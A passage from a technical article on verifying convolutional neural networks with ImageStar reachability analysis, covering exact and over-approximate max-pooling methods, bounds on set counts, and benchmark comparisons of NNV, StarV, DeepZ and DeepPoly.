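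After a ReLU layer, all four pixels of a window may be 0 for every image in the set, so they tie for the maximum. A program should keep only one of them as a candidate for the maximum, since splitting between identical pixels would produce identical sets.

For each decided window, the algorithm copies the winning pixel's anchor and generator values into the output. It also records the undecided windows. At this point, it has one ImageStar with the original predicate, in which the undecided windows' output pixels are still blank.

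The algorithm then takes the undecided windows one at a time and keeps a list of sets, which at first has one entry. For every set in the list and every candidate p in the current window, it makes a new set. It copies p's anchor and generator values into the blank output pixel, and for each other candidate q in the window it adds the row

α1 (v1(q) − v1(p)) + ... + αm (vm(q) − vm(p)) ≤ c(p) − c(q).

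This is the condition that pixel p is at least as large as pixel q, with the variables moved to one side. In the top-left window, taking 4 + α as p and 3 as q gives −α ≤ 1, and swapping them gives α ≤ −1, which are the last constraints of the two sets above. Pixels that are not candidates need no rows because some candidate is always at least as large.

For the image with two varying pixels, the first split gives two sets and the second gives four. The two right-hand output pixels equal 3 in every set.

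| Constraints added | Range of α | Top-left output | Bottom-left output |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ≤ −1, α ≤ 1 | −2 to −1 | 3 | 3 − α |
| α ≥ −1, α ≤ 1 | −1 to 1 | 4 + α | 3 − α |
| α ≥ −1, α ≥ 1 | 1 to 2 | 4 + α | 2 |
| α ≤ −1, α ≥ 1 | none | 3 | 2 |

The union of these sets equals the true reachable set. For any input image, each window has a largest pixel, so the image's α satisfies the constraints of at least one piece, and that piece contains the correct pooled image. Conversely, any α in a piece satisfies the original predicate, so it corresponds to an image in the input set. The added rows guarantee that the copied pixels are the largest in their windows, so the piece maps α to the layer's output for that image.

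### Empty pieces

The last piece in the table contains no images, because no α is both at most −1 and at least 1. It appears because the published algorithm finds the candidates once, for the whole input set, before it splits anything. When α ≤ −1, the pixel 3 − α is at least 4, which settles the maximum of the bottom-left window, but the algorithm still splits on that window.

The published listing includes no test for empty pieces. Keeping them does not make the result wrong, since an empty piece adds no outputs and any later LP over it is infeasible, but it takes extra time and memory. With 200 undecided windows of two candidates each, a program that never removed a piece would end with 2^200 sets, even if only a few hundred contained an image.

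A test for empty stars is simple to add. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, uses an LP solver or an SMT solver to check whether any α satisfies C α ≤ d. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula that includes arithmetic has a solution. If the program tests each new piece immediately and discards the empty ones, the list never holds more sets than there are non-empty pieces.

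Narrowing the quick ranges after each split can avoid some of these tests. In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, a talk on exact analysis with star sets, Bak (2020) recommends shrinking the outer zonotope whenever the program splits a set. The same idea works here. After the split on the top-left window, α lies in [−2, −1] in one piece. The quick range of 3 − α there is [4, 5], which is above 2, so the program decides the bottom-left window without an LP and never creates the empty piece.

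Bak also reports that when his team began tuning its program, unnecessary copies took up most of the running time. Later, solving LPs to find each neuron's input range took the most time. Case splits can easily lead to unnecessary copying, because two sets from the same window differ only in one output pixel and a few constraints.

### ReLU as a two-candidate window

A ReLU works like max pooling on a window that contains only the pixel x and a constant 0. The convolution in the previous section produced images with rows (1 + α, 0) and (1, −1). ReLU leaves the fixed 0 and 1 unchanged and turns the −1 into 0. The first pixel lies between −1 and 3, and its two candidates, 1 + α and 0, are equal at α = −1. The exact output is again two sets:

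- images with rows (1 + α, 0) and (1, 0), where −1 ≤ α ≤ 2;
- the image with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), where −2 ≤ α ≤ −1.

Tran and colleagues apply an operation they call stepReLU to each pixel in turn. If a pixel is never negative, stepReLU leaves the set unchanged. If it is never positive, stepReLU sets the pixel's anchor and generator values to zero. If it can have either sign, stepReLU makes two copies of the set, adds one constraint to each, and zeroes the pixel in the copy where it is negative. Their example, which uses the pixel −1 + α, has a misprint. It gives α ≤ 1 as the condition for both cases, but the pixel is positive when α > 1.

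Checking whether a pixel can take both signs requires fewer LPs than finding its full range. Bak's method first runs the network on one input from the set. If the pixel is positive for that input, a single LP for the minimum shows whether it is always positive. For max pooling, running the network on one image from the set also finds a pixel in every window that can be the maximum, without an LP, so the solver only has to test the other pixels.

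Case splits work for any piecewise linear function. Masara applies them to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope, and to hard tanh, which clips its input to [−1, 1] and so needs up to three cases.

The order in which an analysis processes ReLU and max pooling affects the number of cases. Many networks apply ReLU and then max pooling, and an analysis that follows this order splits first on the signs of the pixels and then on which pixel is largest. For a 2 × 2 window, this can produce 33 combinations. If k of the four pixels are positive, any of those k can be the largest, which gives 32 combinations over all the sign patterns, plus one in which no pixel is positive. But the largest of several ReLU outputs equals the ReLU of the largest input, so swapping the two layers doesn't change the network's output. Together they compute the maximum of the four pixels and 0,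 which gives at most five cases. Tran and colleagues' published algorithm processes the layers in the network's order.

### How many pieces there can be

Tran and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the number of ImageStars that exact max pooling can produce. If the output has height h, width w and nc channels, and the windows have size p1 × p2, the number is at most of the order of

(p1 p2)^(h · w · nc).

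Each of the h · w · nc output pixels has p1 · p2 possible maximum points, so max pooling splits one input set into at most (p1 · p2)^(h · w · nc) sets. The corresponding bound for a ReLU layer on an image with N pixels is 2^N. Bak notes that a network with 300 ReLUs could in theory need 2^300 sets.

The max pooling bound is very loose when few variables describe the input set. The 4 × 4 example has four output pixels and four pixels per window, so the bound is 4^4 = 256, but the true count is 2. A layer that reduces a 224 × 224 × 64 array to 112 × 112 × 64 with 2 × 2 windows has 802,816 output pixels, so its bound has about 483,000 digits. The bound would be the same for an input set containing a single image, which needs no splits.

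Geometry gives a better bound. In a window with two candidates, the two are equal where a linear function of α is zero. With one predicate variable, that is a single point on a line segment. With two variables it is a straight line across a flat region, and with m variables it is a flat slice with m − 1 dimensions. Each undecided window therefore makes at most one straight cut through the set of allowed α. A standard result says that K such cuts divide an m-dimensional convex set into at most

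C(K, 0) + C(K, 1) + ... + C(K, m)

pieces, where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i cuts out of K.

The reason is that a new cut adds one piece for every existing piece it passes through. The earlier cuts divide the new slice, which has only m − 1 dimensions, and the number of parts they create in it equals the number of pieces that the slice passes through. Adding cuts one at a time then gives the sum. For 200 undecided windows with two candidates each, it gives the following bounds:

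| Predicate variables (m) | Largest possible number of non-empty pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 201 |
| 2 | 20,101 |
| 3 | 1,333,501 |
| 15 | about 1.6 × 10²² |
| 200 or more | 2^200, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The first row covers the one-variable line segment towards an adversarial image. The 15-variable row roughly matches Tran and colleagues' mildest brightening attack on MNIST, which alters 15 pixels per digit on average. For that attack, the geometric bound is far too large to rule out an explosion in the number of cases.

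Windows with more than two candidates need more cuts. Along a segment, which of four linear functions is largest can change at most three times, so 200 windows with four candidates each give at most 601 pieces. With more variables, four candidates can produce six cuts, one for each pair.

These counts also bound the number of emptiness tests. If a program tests both new pieces at every split, 200 two-candidate windows need up to 40,200 LPs with one variable and up to 2,667,000 with two. At 0.01 seconds per LP, the figure Tran and colleagues use in their estimate, the tests would take up to about seven minutes or seven and a half hours, respectively. With one variable, the program doesn't need LPs, since each piece is an interval of α.

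The geometric bound holds for one layer at a time. Pieces that leave a max pooling layer have different anchors and generators, so the next layer cuts them in different places. Along a segment, if each of the 201 pieces meets 200 undecided windows in the next layer, the total can reach 201 × 201 = 40,401. After five such layers, the bound is about 3.3 × 10¹¹. But the number of variables stays the same, because exact splits add only constraints.

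The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. The geometric bound is 2,369,936 pieces per layer, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸ for all six layers. The simple bound is 2^300, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer could not store either number of sets, yet exact methods do finish on these networks. Tran and colleagues note in their 2019 paper on star sets that the actual number of stars is usually much smaller than the worst case. For most neurons, most inputs in a small set produce the same sign, so most possible cuts miss the set.

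A worst-case formula is little help in predicting whether a particular exact analysis will finish. That depends on how many windows and ReLUs are undecided on the given input set and how many variables the set has. The number of pieces depends on how many cuts the set crosses, so a long one-dimensional set can need many pieces, while a set with thousands of variables may need only one if it is small enough to miss every cut.

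### What the splits buy

The splits keep the analysis complete, so it never returns "unknown" if it finishes. The pieces are independent, so the program can work on them in parallel.

Exact analysis also finds every image that causes a failure. The 2019 paper proves for star sets that substituting the unsafe α values from every output piece into the original input set gives exactly the set of counterexamples.

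The image with two varying pixels shows how this works. Suppose that a fully connected layer follows the pooling and gives class A, the correct class, a constant score of 7.5. Let the score of class B be the sum of the top-left and bottom-left output pixels. The network fails when B's score is at least 7.5, and the three non-empty pieces give:

| Range of α | Score of B | Where the network fails |
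|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3 + (3 − α) = 6 − α | α ≤ −1.5 |
| −1 to 1 | (4 + α) + (3 − α) = 7 | nowhere |
| 1 to 2 | (4 + α) + 2 = 6 + α | α ≥ 1.5 |

The counterexamples are all the images with α between −2 and −1.5 or between 1.5 and 2. In the first range, pixel (1, 2) lies between 2 and 2.5 and pixel (3, 2) between 4.5 and 5. In the second range, pixel (1, 2) lies between 5.5 and 6 and pixel (3, 2) between 1 and 1.5. The network classifies the original image, at α = 0, correctly.

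An attack algorithm that starts from the original image would find a failure on one side and could stop there. Unlike the exact analysis, it would not show that there is another failure on the other side, or that every image with α strictly between −1.5 and 1.5 is safe.

Tran and colleagues give another reason to keep exact methods even when they are slow. Measuring how much an over-approximate set adds to the true set requires computing both, which can be done on a network that the exact method can handle.

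If only a yes-or-no verdict matters, the program can stop at the first unsafe piece, but it must check every piece to prove a network robust. An unsafe network may therefore take less time to check than a safe one.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A single set can also represent the cases exactly. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, use hybrid zonotopes, in which some variables range continuously from −1 to 1, others can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations link them all. Each binary variable can switch between two cases, so one hybrid zonotope can describe a shape that would otherwise require many ImageStars.

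For the top-left window, the same idea works with a binary variable z that is 0 or 1, and an output pixel y that satisfies

y ≥ 4 + α, y ≥ 3, y ≤ 4 + α + (1 − z), and y ≤ 3 + 3z.

If z = 1, these inequalities force y = 4 + α and α ≥ −1. If z = 0, they force y = 3 and α ≤ −1. One description therefore covers both sets from the case split. Each window that needs a binary variable adds only a few rows to this description, whereas splitting on it could double the number of sets.

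The cases still remain, because finding the smallest margin over such a set is a mixed-integer program. Some of its variables can take only discrete values, and a solver may have to search through many combinations of them. Before solving, Zhang and Xu therefore rewrite the convolution and pooling layers as fully connected ones, with each pooled pixel as the maximum of a list of inputs, and then reduce the number of neurons while keeping a bound on the error. The result is an over-approximation, with exact analysis as a special case.

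## Max pooling without splitting: one new variable per undecided window

Case splits keep max pooling exact, but the number of sets can grow too quickly on a large network. Tran and colleagues therefore give a second method, which returns a single ImageStar however many windows are undecided. For each undecided window, it adds a new predicate variable β for the output and limits β with linear constraints, without tracking which pixel is the largest.

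In the top-left window of the 4 × 4 example, the pixels are 0, 4 + α, 2 and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The constraints on β are

β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, and β ≤ 6.

The first two make the output at least as large as each max-point candidate. The third caps it at the largest value that any pixel in the window can take. The other three windows are decided and output 3, so the new set is:

```
anchor        generator for α    generator for β
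0  3          0  0               1  0
3  3          0  0               0  0
```

The predicate keeps −2 ≤ α ≤ 2 and gains the three constraints above. The generator for α is now zero everywhere, but α stays in the predicate because β depends on it.

### Why the set contains every true output

Any image in the input set has an α that satisfies the old predicate. For each undecided window, let β be the largest pixel in that window. This β is at least as large as every pixel in the window, and it cannot exceed the cap because no pixel does. All the new constraints therefore hold. Since α and these β values give the pooled image, the new set contains it.

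The argument holds as long as the cap is a valid upper bound. If a program uses a quick estimate of 7 instead of 6, the resulting set is larger but still sound.

The converse fails, since α = −2 and β = 6 satisfy every constraint although the true output at α = −2 is 3. The reachable set is still exact in this example despite the error, because no other output pixel depends on α. The first pixel ranges from 3 to 6 and the rest equal 3. The error matters when a later layer combines β with something else that depends on α.

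In the image with two varying pixels, where pixel (3, 2) is 3 − α, the 2020 rule gives the top-left window a variable β1 of at most 6 and the bottom-left window a variable β2 of at most 5. Suppose class A, the correct class, has a constant score of 8.5 and class B's score is the sum of the two pooled pixels. The true score of B never exceeds 8, so the network is robust. But the constraints allow β1 = 6 and β2 = 5 together, which gives B a score of 11, so the analysis returns "unknown".

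The relaxation is loose only in its upper bound on each β. If an LP minimises a sum of pooled pixels with positive weights, it lowers each β until it equals the largest pixel in its window, so the minimum is exact when the set entering the layer is exact. The upper bound matters when the LP increases β, as it does here because the pooled pixels raise a rival's score.

### Variables and constraints

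The algorithm in the appendix to the extended paper adds one variable and N + 1 constraints for each undecided window of N pixels. One constraint per pixel bounds β from below, and the last caps it from above. A 2 × 2 window therefore adds five rows to C. In the top-left window, β ≥ 0 and β ≥ 2 are redundant. A program could drop the rows for all pixels that are not candidates.

In the worst case, every output pixel needs a new variable. For the layer in the previous section, which has 802,816 output pixels, this adds up to 4,014,080 new constraints, still far below the worst-case number of sets from exact splitting.

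Every later LP includes the new variables, and later layers must process an extra generator image for each one. The pooling layer itself also needs some LPs, because the program still has to search for max-point candidates.

### A sloped upper bound

The 2020 rule is not the tightest one. Max pooling over two values a and b satisfies

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),

because ReLU(a − b) is a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. In the top-left window, a is 4 + α and b is 3, so a − b = 1 + α, which lies between −1 and 3. The usual triangle around a ReLU has the upper side u(x − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, this gives

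ReLU(1 + α) ≤ 3(1 + α + 1)/4 = 1.5 + 0.75α.

Adding b = 3 gives β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α. This bound equals the true output at both ends, 3 at α = −2 and 6 at α = 2.

In the (α, β) plane, the region allowed by the 2020 rule has height 3 from α = −2 to α = −1, then shrinks linearly to height 0 at α = 2, for an area of 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. With the sloped bound, the region is a triangle with corners (−2, 3), (−1, 3) and (2, 6) and area 1.5. No set that is defined by linear constraints on α and β and contains the true outputs can be smaller, because any such set must also contain every point between them.

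The same steps for the bottom-left window of the two-pixel image give β2 ≤ 3.5 − 0.75α. Adding the two sloped bounds cancels α and leaves β1 + β2 ≤ 8. Class A's score of 8.5 is above this bound, so the proof that failed under the 2020 rule succeeds without a split.

Sloped bounds for max pooling existed before ImageStars. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) credits Ehlers (2017) with relaxations of both ReLU and max pooling. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) lists Ehlers's rule, from the verifier Planet, next to DeepPoly's. In the top-left window, the four rules compare as follows:

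| Rule | Lower bounds on β | Upper bound on β | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| ImageStar, 2020 | 3 and 4 + α | 6 | 7.5 |
| Planet | 3 and 4 + α | 5 + α | 3.5 |
| Triangle around ReLU(a − b) | 3 and 4 + α | 4.5 + 0.75α | 1.5 |

DeepPoly uses the same upper bound as the 2020 rule but keeps only one lower bound, so the 2020 rule is never looser for the same pixel ranges.

### Windows in which several pixels vary

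With more than one varying pixel, the choice of upper bound is less clear. The 2022 paper notes that max pooling had no agreed standard relaxation, and it proposes three upper bounds to use together in CNN-Abs, its verifier. Suppose pixel a_i lies between l_i and u_i. Two of the bounds have the form

β ≤ λ + Σ max(0, u_i − λ) (a_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i),

where λ is either the largest lower bound in the window or the smallest upper bound that is not below it. Constant pixels drop out of the sum. To see why the bound is valid, consider the pixel that is the largest in a given image. Its term plus λ is a straight line that equals λ when the pixel is at its minimum and u_i when it is at its maximum. This line never lies below the pixel's own value, since λ is at least l_i. The terms of the other pixels are never negative, so they can only raise the bound.

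The third bound uses the pixel a_f with the highest upper bound u_f, and the second-highest upper bound u_s:

β ≤ a_f + (u_f − a_f)(u_s − l_f)/(u_f − l_f).

In the top-left window, all three reduce to 4.5 + 0.75α. Under this rule, a four-pixel window needs seven rows instead of five, but still only one variable.

The paper proves that the three bounds together are at least as tight as the rules of Planet, DeepPoly and a third verifier, CNN-Cert, combined. In a small example that adds the outputs of two pooling windows sharing an input, the older rules bound the sum by 7, the same as plain ranges do, and the new ones bound it by 6.5. On 900 robustness queries for MNIST networks, CNN-Abs solved 573, and Marabou, the verifier it is built on, solved 506. This gain can't be credited to the pooling rule alone, since CNN-Abs also simplifies the network before solving.

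The CNN-Abs bounds use only the separate range of each pixel, whereas the triangle uses the range of the difference a − b. Either can be tighter. Suppose first that a and b vary independently between 0 and 1. The CNN-Abs bounds are then β ≤ a + b and β ≤ 1. The triangle gives β ≤ (a + b + 1)/2, which is the average of those two bounds, so it is never tighter than the smaller one.

Now let a = 4 + α and b = 4 + 0.5α, with α between −2 and 2 again. The difference is 0.5α, which lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle gives β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α. At α = 0, where both pixels equal 4, the triangle allows β up to 4.5. The CNN-Abs bounds allow 5.5, because the separate ranges [2, 6] and [3, 5] don't capture that the pixels rise and fall together. Pixels in one window of an ImageStar often share variables, particularly after a convolution, so the difference is worth tracking. A tool could also keep both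 kinds of bound, which would add rows but no variables.

The triangle gives looser bounds in the independent case because it treats a − b as a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) derives the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU whose several inputs each have their own range. In the independent case, this relaxation gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ a and ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b, and adding b recovers the two better bounds. The full description can need exponentially many inequalities, but the paper's method finds a violated one in linear time, so an LP can add them as needed.

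Methods that avoid LPs are more restricted, generally allowing only one upper and one lower line per window. The CNN-Abs paper left open which pair is tightest. Later in 2022, *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* claimed provably tightest lines for a single max pooling output. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds its lines from the two largest upper bounds and the two largest lower bounds in the window.

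### Rewriting max pooling as ReLU layers

The identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) also lets a tool remove max pooling from the network. The resulting "reluified" network computes the same function using only affine and ReLU layers, so any verifier that handles those two layer types can analyse it with its existing ReLU relaxation.

A window with pixels a, b, c and d needs three comparisons. The first ReLU layer finds the larger of a and b and the larger of c and d, and the second compares the two results. Each comparison uses one ReLU, but the network must also carry b and d through the first layer and one of the two results through the second. If the pixels come from an earlier ReLU layer, they are never negative, so one ReLU carries each value unchanged. The total is then six ReLUs, four in the first layer and two in the second. If the pixels can be negative, each carried value v needs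 two ReLUs, since v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), and the total rises to nine.

At six ReLUs per window, the pooling layer with 802,816 outputs becomes two ReLU layers with a total of 4,816,896 ReLUs. Most of them add little work to a star-based analysis, because a ReLU whose input has a fixed sign adds no variable. For non-negative pixels, only the three comparisons can be undecided. They add at most three variables and nine constraints per window, compared with one variable and five constraints under the 2020 rule. In the top-left window, only the comparison between 4 + α and 3 is undecided, so the ReLU version adds one variable and three constraints.

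Exact analysis can create more cases than it needs. A four-pixel window has four possible maxima, but the three comparisons used to find the maximum have eight possible outcomes. The extra cases differ only in which of two losing pixels is larger, which does not affect the output.

The rewriting is exact in real arithmetic but can change the rounding. For a = 1 and b = −100,000,000 in single precision, a − b rounds to 100,000,000, and adding b gives 0 instead of the correct value, 1. Values inside trained classifiers are usually far smaller, which makes the error smaller too, but a proof about the rewritten network still strictly applies to a slightly different program from the original.

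Verifiers differ in which form of the network they take. The 2025 paper on StarV by Tran and colleagues compares verifiers on VGG16, a large photo classifier. It gives results for DeepPoly and Marabou on the original network, and for the CROWN family and nnenum, another verifier built on star sets, on the reluified one. It has results for NNV and StarV's ordinary ImageStars on both.

### The rule in current versions of NNV and StarV

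No tighter rule for max pooling has been announced for NNV or StarV. VeriVITAL, the research group that maintains NNV, says in the documentation page *ImageStar & VolumeStar* that max pooling needs "LP-based splitting or approximation", but gives no formula. Its *NNV 3.0 Summary*, which covers the version published in 2026, lists major additions such as sets for video data and support for graph neural networks, but no new pooling relaxation.

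The StarV paper lists exact, approximate and relaxed methods among its analyses, but its new algorithms for convolutional networks concern sparse storage, convolution and average pooling.

Both tools probably still use the 2020 cap on their original-network path, though only the source code could confirm this. For ReLU, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* documents the full triangle, with one new variable per undecided neuron. A user who wants a sloped bound for pooling can therefore get one by reluifying the network first, if there is enough memory for the extra layers.

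### Skipping some of the linear programs

The over-approximate method avoids splits but still solves LPs to find the pixel ranges. NNV's relaxed mode solves only some of these LPs, controlled by a setting that VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference* calls relaxFactor. At 0, the default, NNV solves every LP it needs, and at 1 it solves none and uses quick estimates instead.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list four ways to choose which LPs to solve: by range, by area, by bound or at random. Ranking by range prioritizes neurons with the widest estimated ranges, while ranking by area prioritizes those with the largest estimated triangles. The two rankings can differ. A neuron with an estimated range of [−10, 0.1] has a width of 10.1 but a triangle of area 0.5, because its output is zero over most of that range. One with a range of [−2, 2] has a width of 4 and a triangle of area 2. Ranking by bound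 uses the estimated bounds themselves, and the random choice ignores the estimates.

The over-approximation from a skipped LP carries into later layers. In the smooth attack from earlier, the pixel x = 1 + α1 − α2 has a true range of [0.5, 1.5] but a quick range of [−3, 5]. If the tool skips the LPs that would show x is always positive, it treats the ReLU as undecided and adds a variable y with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 5(x + 3)/8. The output y can then reach 2.8125, though the true output never exceeds 1.5.

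Suppose a max pooling window in the second layer holds y and a constant 2. The true output is always 2, but y can exceed 2 in the looser set, so the window becomes undecided and adds its own variable β. The upper bound on β is 2.8125 if the tool solves LPs at this layer, and 5, the upper end of y's own range, if it uses quick ranges again. Solving every LP at the second layer does not recover the lost precision, because those LPs run over a set that is already too large.

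The ACAS Xu results in *NNV 2.0* give a measure of this trade-off. The earlier figures were for safety property 3, and the tests on property 4 show the same pattern. Each property covers 45 networks, of which 42 satisfy it.

| Method | Property 3: proofs | Property 3: seconds | Property 4: proofs | Property 4: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 42 | 521.9 | 42 | 89.85 |
| Over-approximate, no LPs skipped | 29 | 0.64 | 32 | 0.65 |
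| 25% of LPs skipped | 8 | 0.62 | 6 | 0.64 |
| 50% skipped | 2 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 75% skipped | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.36 |
| All skipped | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

Skipping a quarter of the LPs saved at most 3% of the time and lost 47 of the 61 proofs. The saving may be small because a poor estimate makes more neurons undecided, as in the example above, which adds variables to the remaining LPs.

MATLAB's commercial verification toolbox proved 10 cases for property 3 and 2 for property 4 in about 0.14 seconds each. NNV with a quarter of its LPs skipped proved slightly more cases but took more than four times as long. The relaxed settings therefore offered little advantage on these networks.

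The ACAS Xu networks are small and fully connected, with no pooling layers, so these figures measure only the effect of skipping LPs at ReLUs. On an image classifier, where LPs for millions of pixels may take hours, skipping them could save far more time, but it could also introduce slack in far more places.

In tests on two recurrent networks that read an MNIST digit as a sequence, Tran and colleagues also proved the most cases when StarV solved LPs for the ranges. They proved the fewest when StarV both estimated the ranges and removed older predicate variables to save memory.

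## Controlled comparisons on small image classifiers

Researchers can't tell from the proofs alone how many images a tool will certify or how long it will take, so they run tests in which they fix the network, the images and the attack and change only the verification method. Small classifiers suit these tests because most methods can finish on them.

### The 2020 tests on MNIST

Tran and colleagues trained small, medium and large convolutional networks on MNIST, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. They chose 100 images that the networks classify correctly and applied the version of the brightening attack that darkens bright pixels, with threshold d and fraction δ.

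Lowering d increases the number of attacked pixels, which averages 15 per image at d = 250, 21 at d = 245 and 25 at d = 240. Raising δ widens the range of values each attacked pixel can take. The three values of d and three values of δ give nine attacks per network.

For each attack, Tran and colleagues counted the images on which over-approximate ImageStar analysis proved the network robust. They did the same with their own version of DeepPoly. These are the results for the mildest and the harshest attack:

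| Network | Attack | ImageStar: proved | DeepPoly version: proved | ImageStar: seconds | DeepPoly version: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | d = 250, δ = 0.005 | 87 | 86 | 16.28 | 11.24 |
| Small | d = 240, δ = 0.015 | 71 | 65 | 118.58 | 54.23 |
| Medium | d = 250, δ = 0.005 | 99 | 86 | 52.09 | 213.86 |
| Medium | d = 240, δ = 0.015 | 88 | 38 | 2,461.89 | 3,148.16 |
| Large | d = 250, δ = 0.005 | 99 | 90 | 67.45 | 917.23 |
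| Large | d = 240, δ = 0.015 | 99 | out of memory | 1,522.50 | none |

The times appear to be totals for all 100 images, because a 2025 rerun of the small network lists per-image times about one-hundredth as long.

ImageStar proved more images robust in all 27 combinations of network and attack. On the small network it proved one to seven more images, but the DeepPoly version was 1.3 to 2.2 times faster. On the medium network ImageStar proved up to 50 more images and was also faster, by about 4 times under the mildest attack and 1.3 times under the harshest.

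Tran and colleagues report that ImageStar was on average 16.65 times faster than the DeepPoly version on the large network. The average covers only five attacks because the DeepPoly version ran out of memory on the other four.

ImageStar's running time increases sharply with δ. On the medium network at d = 250, it rose from 52 to 749 seconds as δ went from 0.005 to 0.015, while the number of proofs stayed at 99. The slowdown is probably due to a wider input set leaving more neurons undecided.

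These input sets are all small. At δ = 0.015 an attacked pixel varies by at most 3.8 of 255 grey levels, and only about 25 of the 784 pixels vary. Tran and colleagues say that input set size is the most important factor in performance. They believe that every current method, including theirs, scales to large networks only when the input set is small.

### Images without a proof

Under the strongest attack on the small network, ImageStar could not prove 29 images robust. The network may actually misclassify some of these under attack, and no sound method can certify those. Tran and colleagues do not report how many, so the number of images that could be proved robust is unknown.

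For every δ, the input set contains the image in which every attacked pixel is 0, so no proof is possible if the network mislabels that image. Running the network once on each such image would find some of the cases that cannot be proved.

At d = 250 on the small network, ImageStar proved 87 images robust at all three values of δ. We would expect this pattern if the network fails on the other 13. In that case, ImageStar proved every image that could be proved, and the DeepPoly version missed between one and four. If the 13 are robust, both methods are looser than the figures suggest.

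The number of images proved robust is a lower bound on the number that are robust. Tran and colleagues remark that deeper networks seem more robust than shallow ones, based on the MNIST results and their tests on the VGG photo classifiers. But there are only three MNIST networks, and they also differ in accuracy, so the MNIST comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of better training.

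ImageStar proved 99 images robust on the large network at d = 250 and 100 at d = 245, even though the attack changes more pixels at d = 245. This is possible because neither input set contains the other. For example, a pixel of value 247 keeps that value at d = 250 but must drop almost to zero at d = 245.

### Rivals rewritten inside NNV

For the MNIST tests, Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly in NNV instead of running the original programs. This let them compare all the methods in the same programming language and on the same machine, but the comparison's reliability depends on the quality of their versions.

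Their zonotope version of DeepZ did not verify any image on any of the three networks. On one image of the digit 0, with d = 250 and δ = 0.05, it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 seconds for ImageStar and 0.3 for the DeepPoly version, and its output ranges were too wide to prove anything. Tran and colleagues blame the many new variables that the zonotope method introduces.

It is suspicious that DeepZ proves nothing on a 98%-accurate digit classifier when 15 to 25 pixels vary by only a few grey levels. Its looser enclosure of each ReLU can explain some of the lost proofs, but is a poor explanation for losing all of them.

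The DeepPoly version did much better, but the 2020 paper does not compare it with the original program. DeepPoly's precision depends on how far a program substitutes its bounds back towards the input, so a reimplementation that stops early would still be sound but would give looser bounds. The memory errors may also come from the Matlab code rather than the method, so the 50-image gap on the medium network is weaker evidence about DeepPoly itself than it looks.

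### The original DeepZ on CIFAR-10

An appendix to the 2020 paper has the fairer test, in which Tran and colleagues compared ImageStar with the original DeepZ, as implemented in the ERAN tool. They used ERAN's only CIFAR-10 network with max pooling, which has four convolutional, two max pooling, seven ReLU and three fully connected layers.

Without any attack, the network correctly classified only 48 of the 100 images that came with ERAN, and the test covers those 48. The test uses the version of the brightening attack that raises pixel values.

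| δ | DeepZ: proved | ImageStar: proved | DeepZ: seconds | ImageStar: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 | 78.05 |
| 0.008 | 46 | 47 | 122 | 155.45 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 47 | 123 | 153.67 |
| 0.012 | 44 | 46 | 130 | 454.44 |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 | 468.49 |

The gap is now at most two images. ImageStar was faster only at the smallest δ, and at δ = 0.015 it took 3.6 times as long as DeepZ. DeepZ's time hardly changes because it solves no LPs, while ImageStar must solve more as the input set grows.

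If these times are totals for the 48 images, the original DeepZ needed less than 3 seconds per image on this network. The rewritten version needed 93 seconds for one MNIST digit on a network that Tran and colleagues call small. The attacks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a time about thirty times longer on a small network suggests that the rewrite is slower than the original.

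With only 48 images, a lead of two could easily disappear on another sample. Most likely, ImageStar is slightly more precise than DeepZ and considerably slower on wider sets. Someone who only wants verdicts could run DeepZ first and use ImageStar on the four images DeepZ leaves undecided.

### The MNIST tests again, in StarV

In 2025, Tran and colleagues repeated the MNIST tests to compare StarV with NNV. StarV is written in Python and NNV in Matlab, so the rerun also checks one implementation of ImageStars against another. Hoang-Dung Tran is the first author of both papers, so the rerun is not an independent replication. Outsiders can rerun the original tests, since VeriVITAL's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* links to a runnable copy of the 2020 code.

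NNV reproduced its 2020 counts for 26 of the 27 combinations. The exception is the large network at d = 245 and δ = 0.015, where NNV proved 100 images robust in 2020 and 99 in the rerun. StarV also proved 99 for that combination. Tran and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two NNV counts.

Across all 27 combinations, StarV proved five more cases than NNV out of 2,700, four of them on the small network. For example, at d = 240 and δ = 0.015, StarV proved 73 images robust and NNV proved 71. If StarV's proofs are right, at least two of the images that NNV failed to prove in that setting are robust, and NNV missed them because its reachable set was too loose.

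StarV's plain ImageStars were faster than NNV 2.0 in every case, by 1.5 to 2.7 times on the small network and by up to 6.9 times on the medium and large ones. Tran and colleagues credit a technique that lets StarV work on whole feature maps instead of single pixels, but they do not isolate its effect. The choice of LP solver could account for part of the gain, since StarV supports Gurobi and GLPK while NNV 2.0 uses Matlab's linprog by default. StarV's sparse format, which targets much larger networks, was usually slower than its plain ImageStars on these networks.

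### The oval21 results

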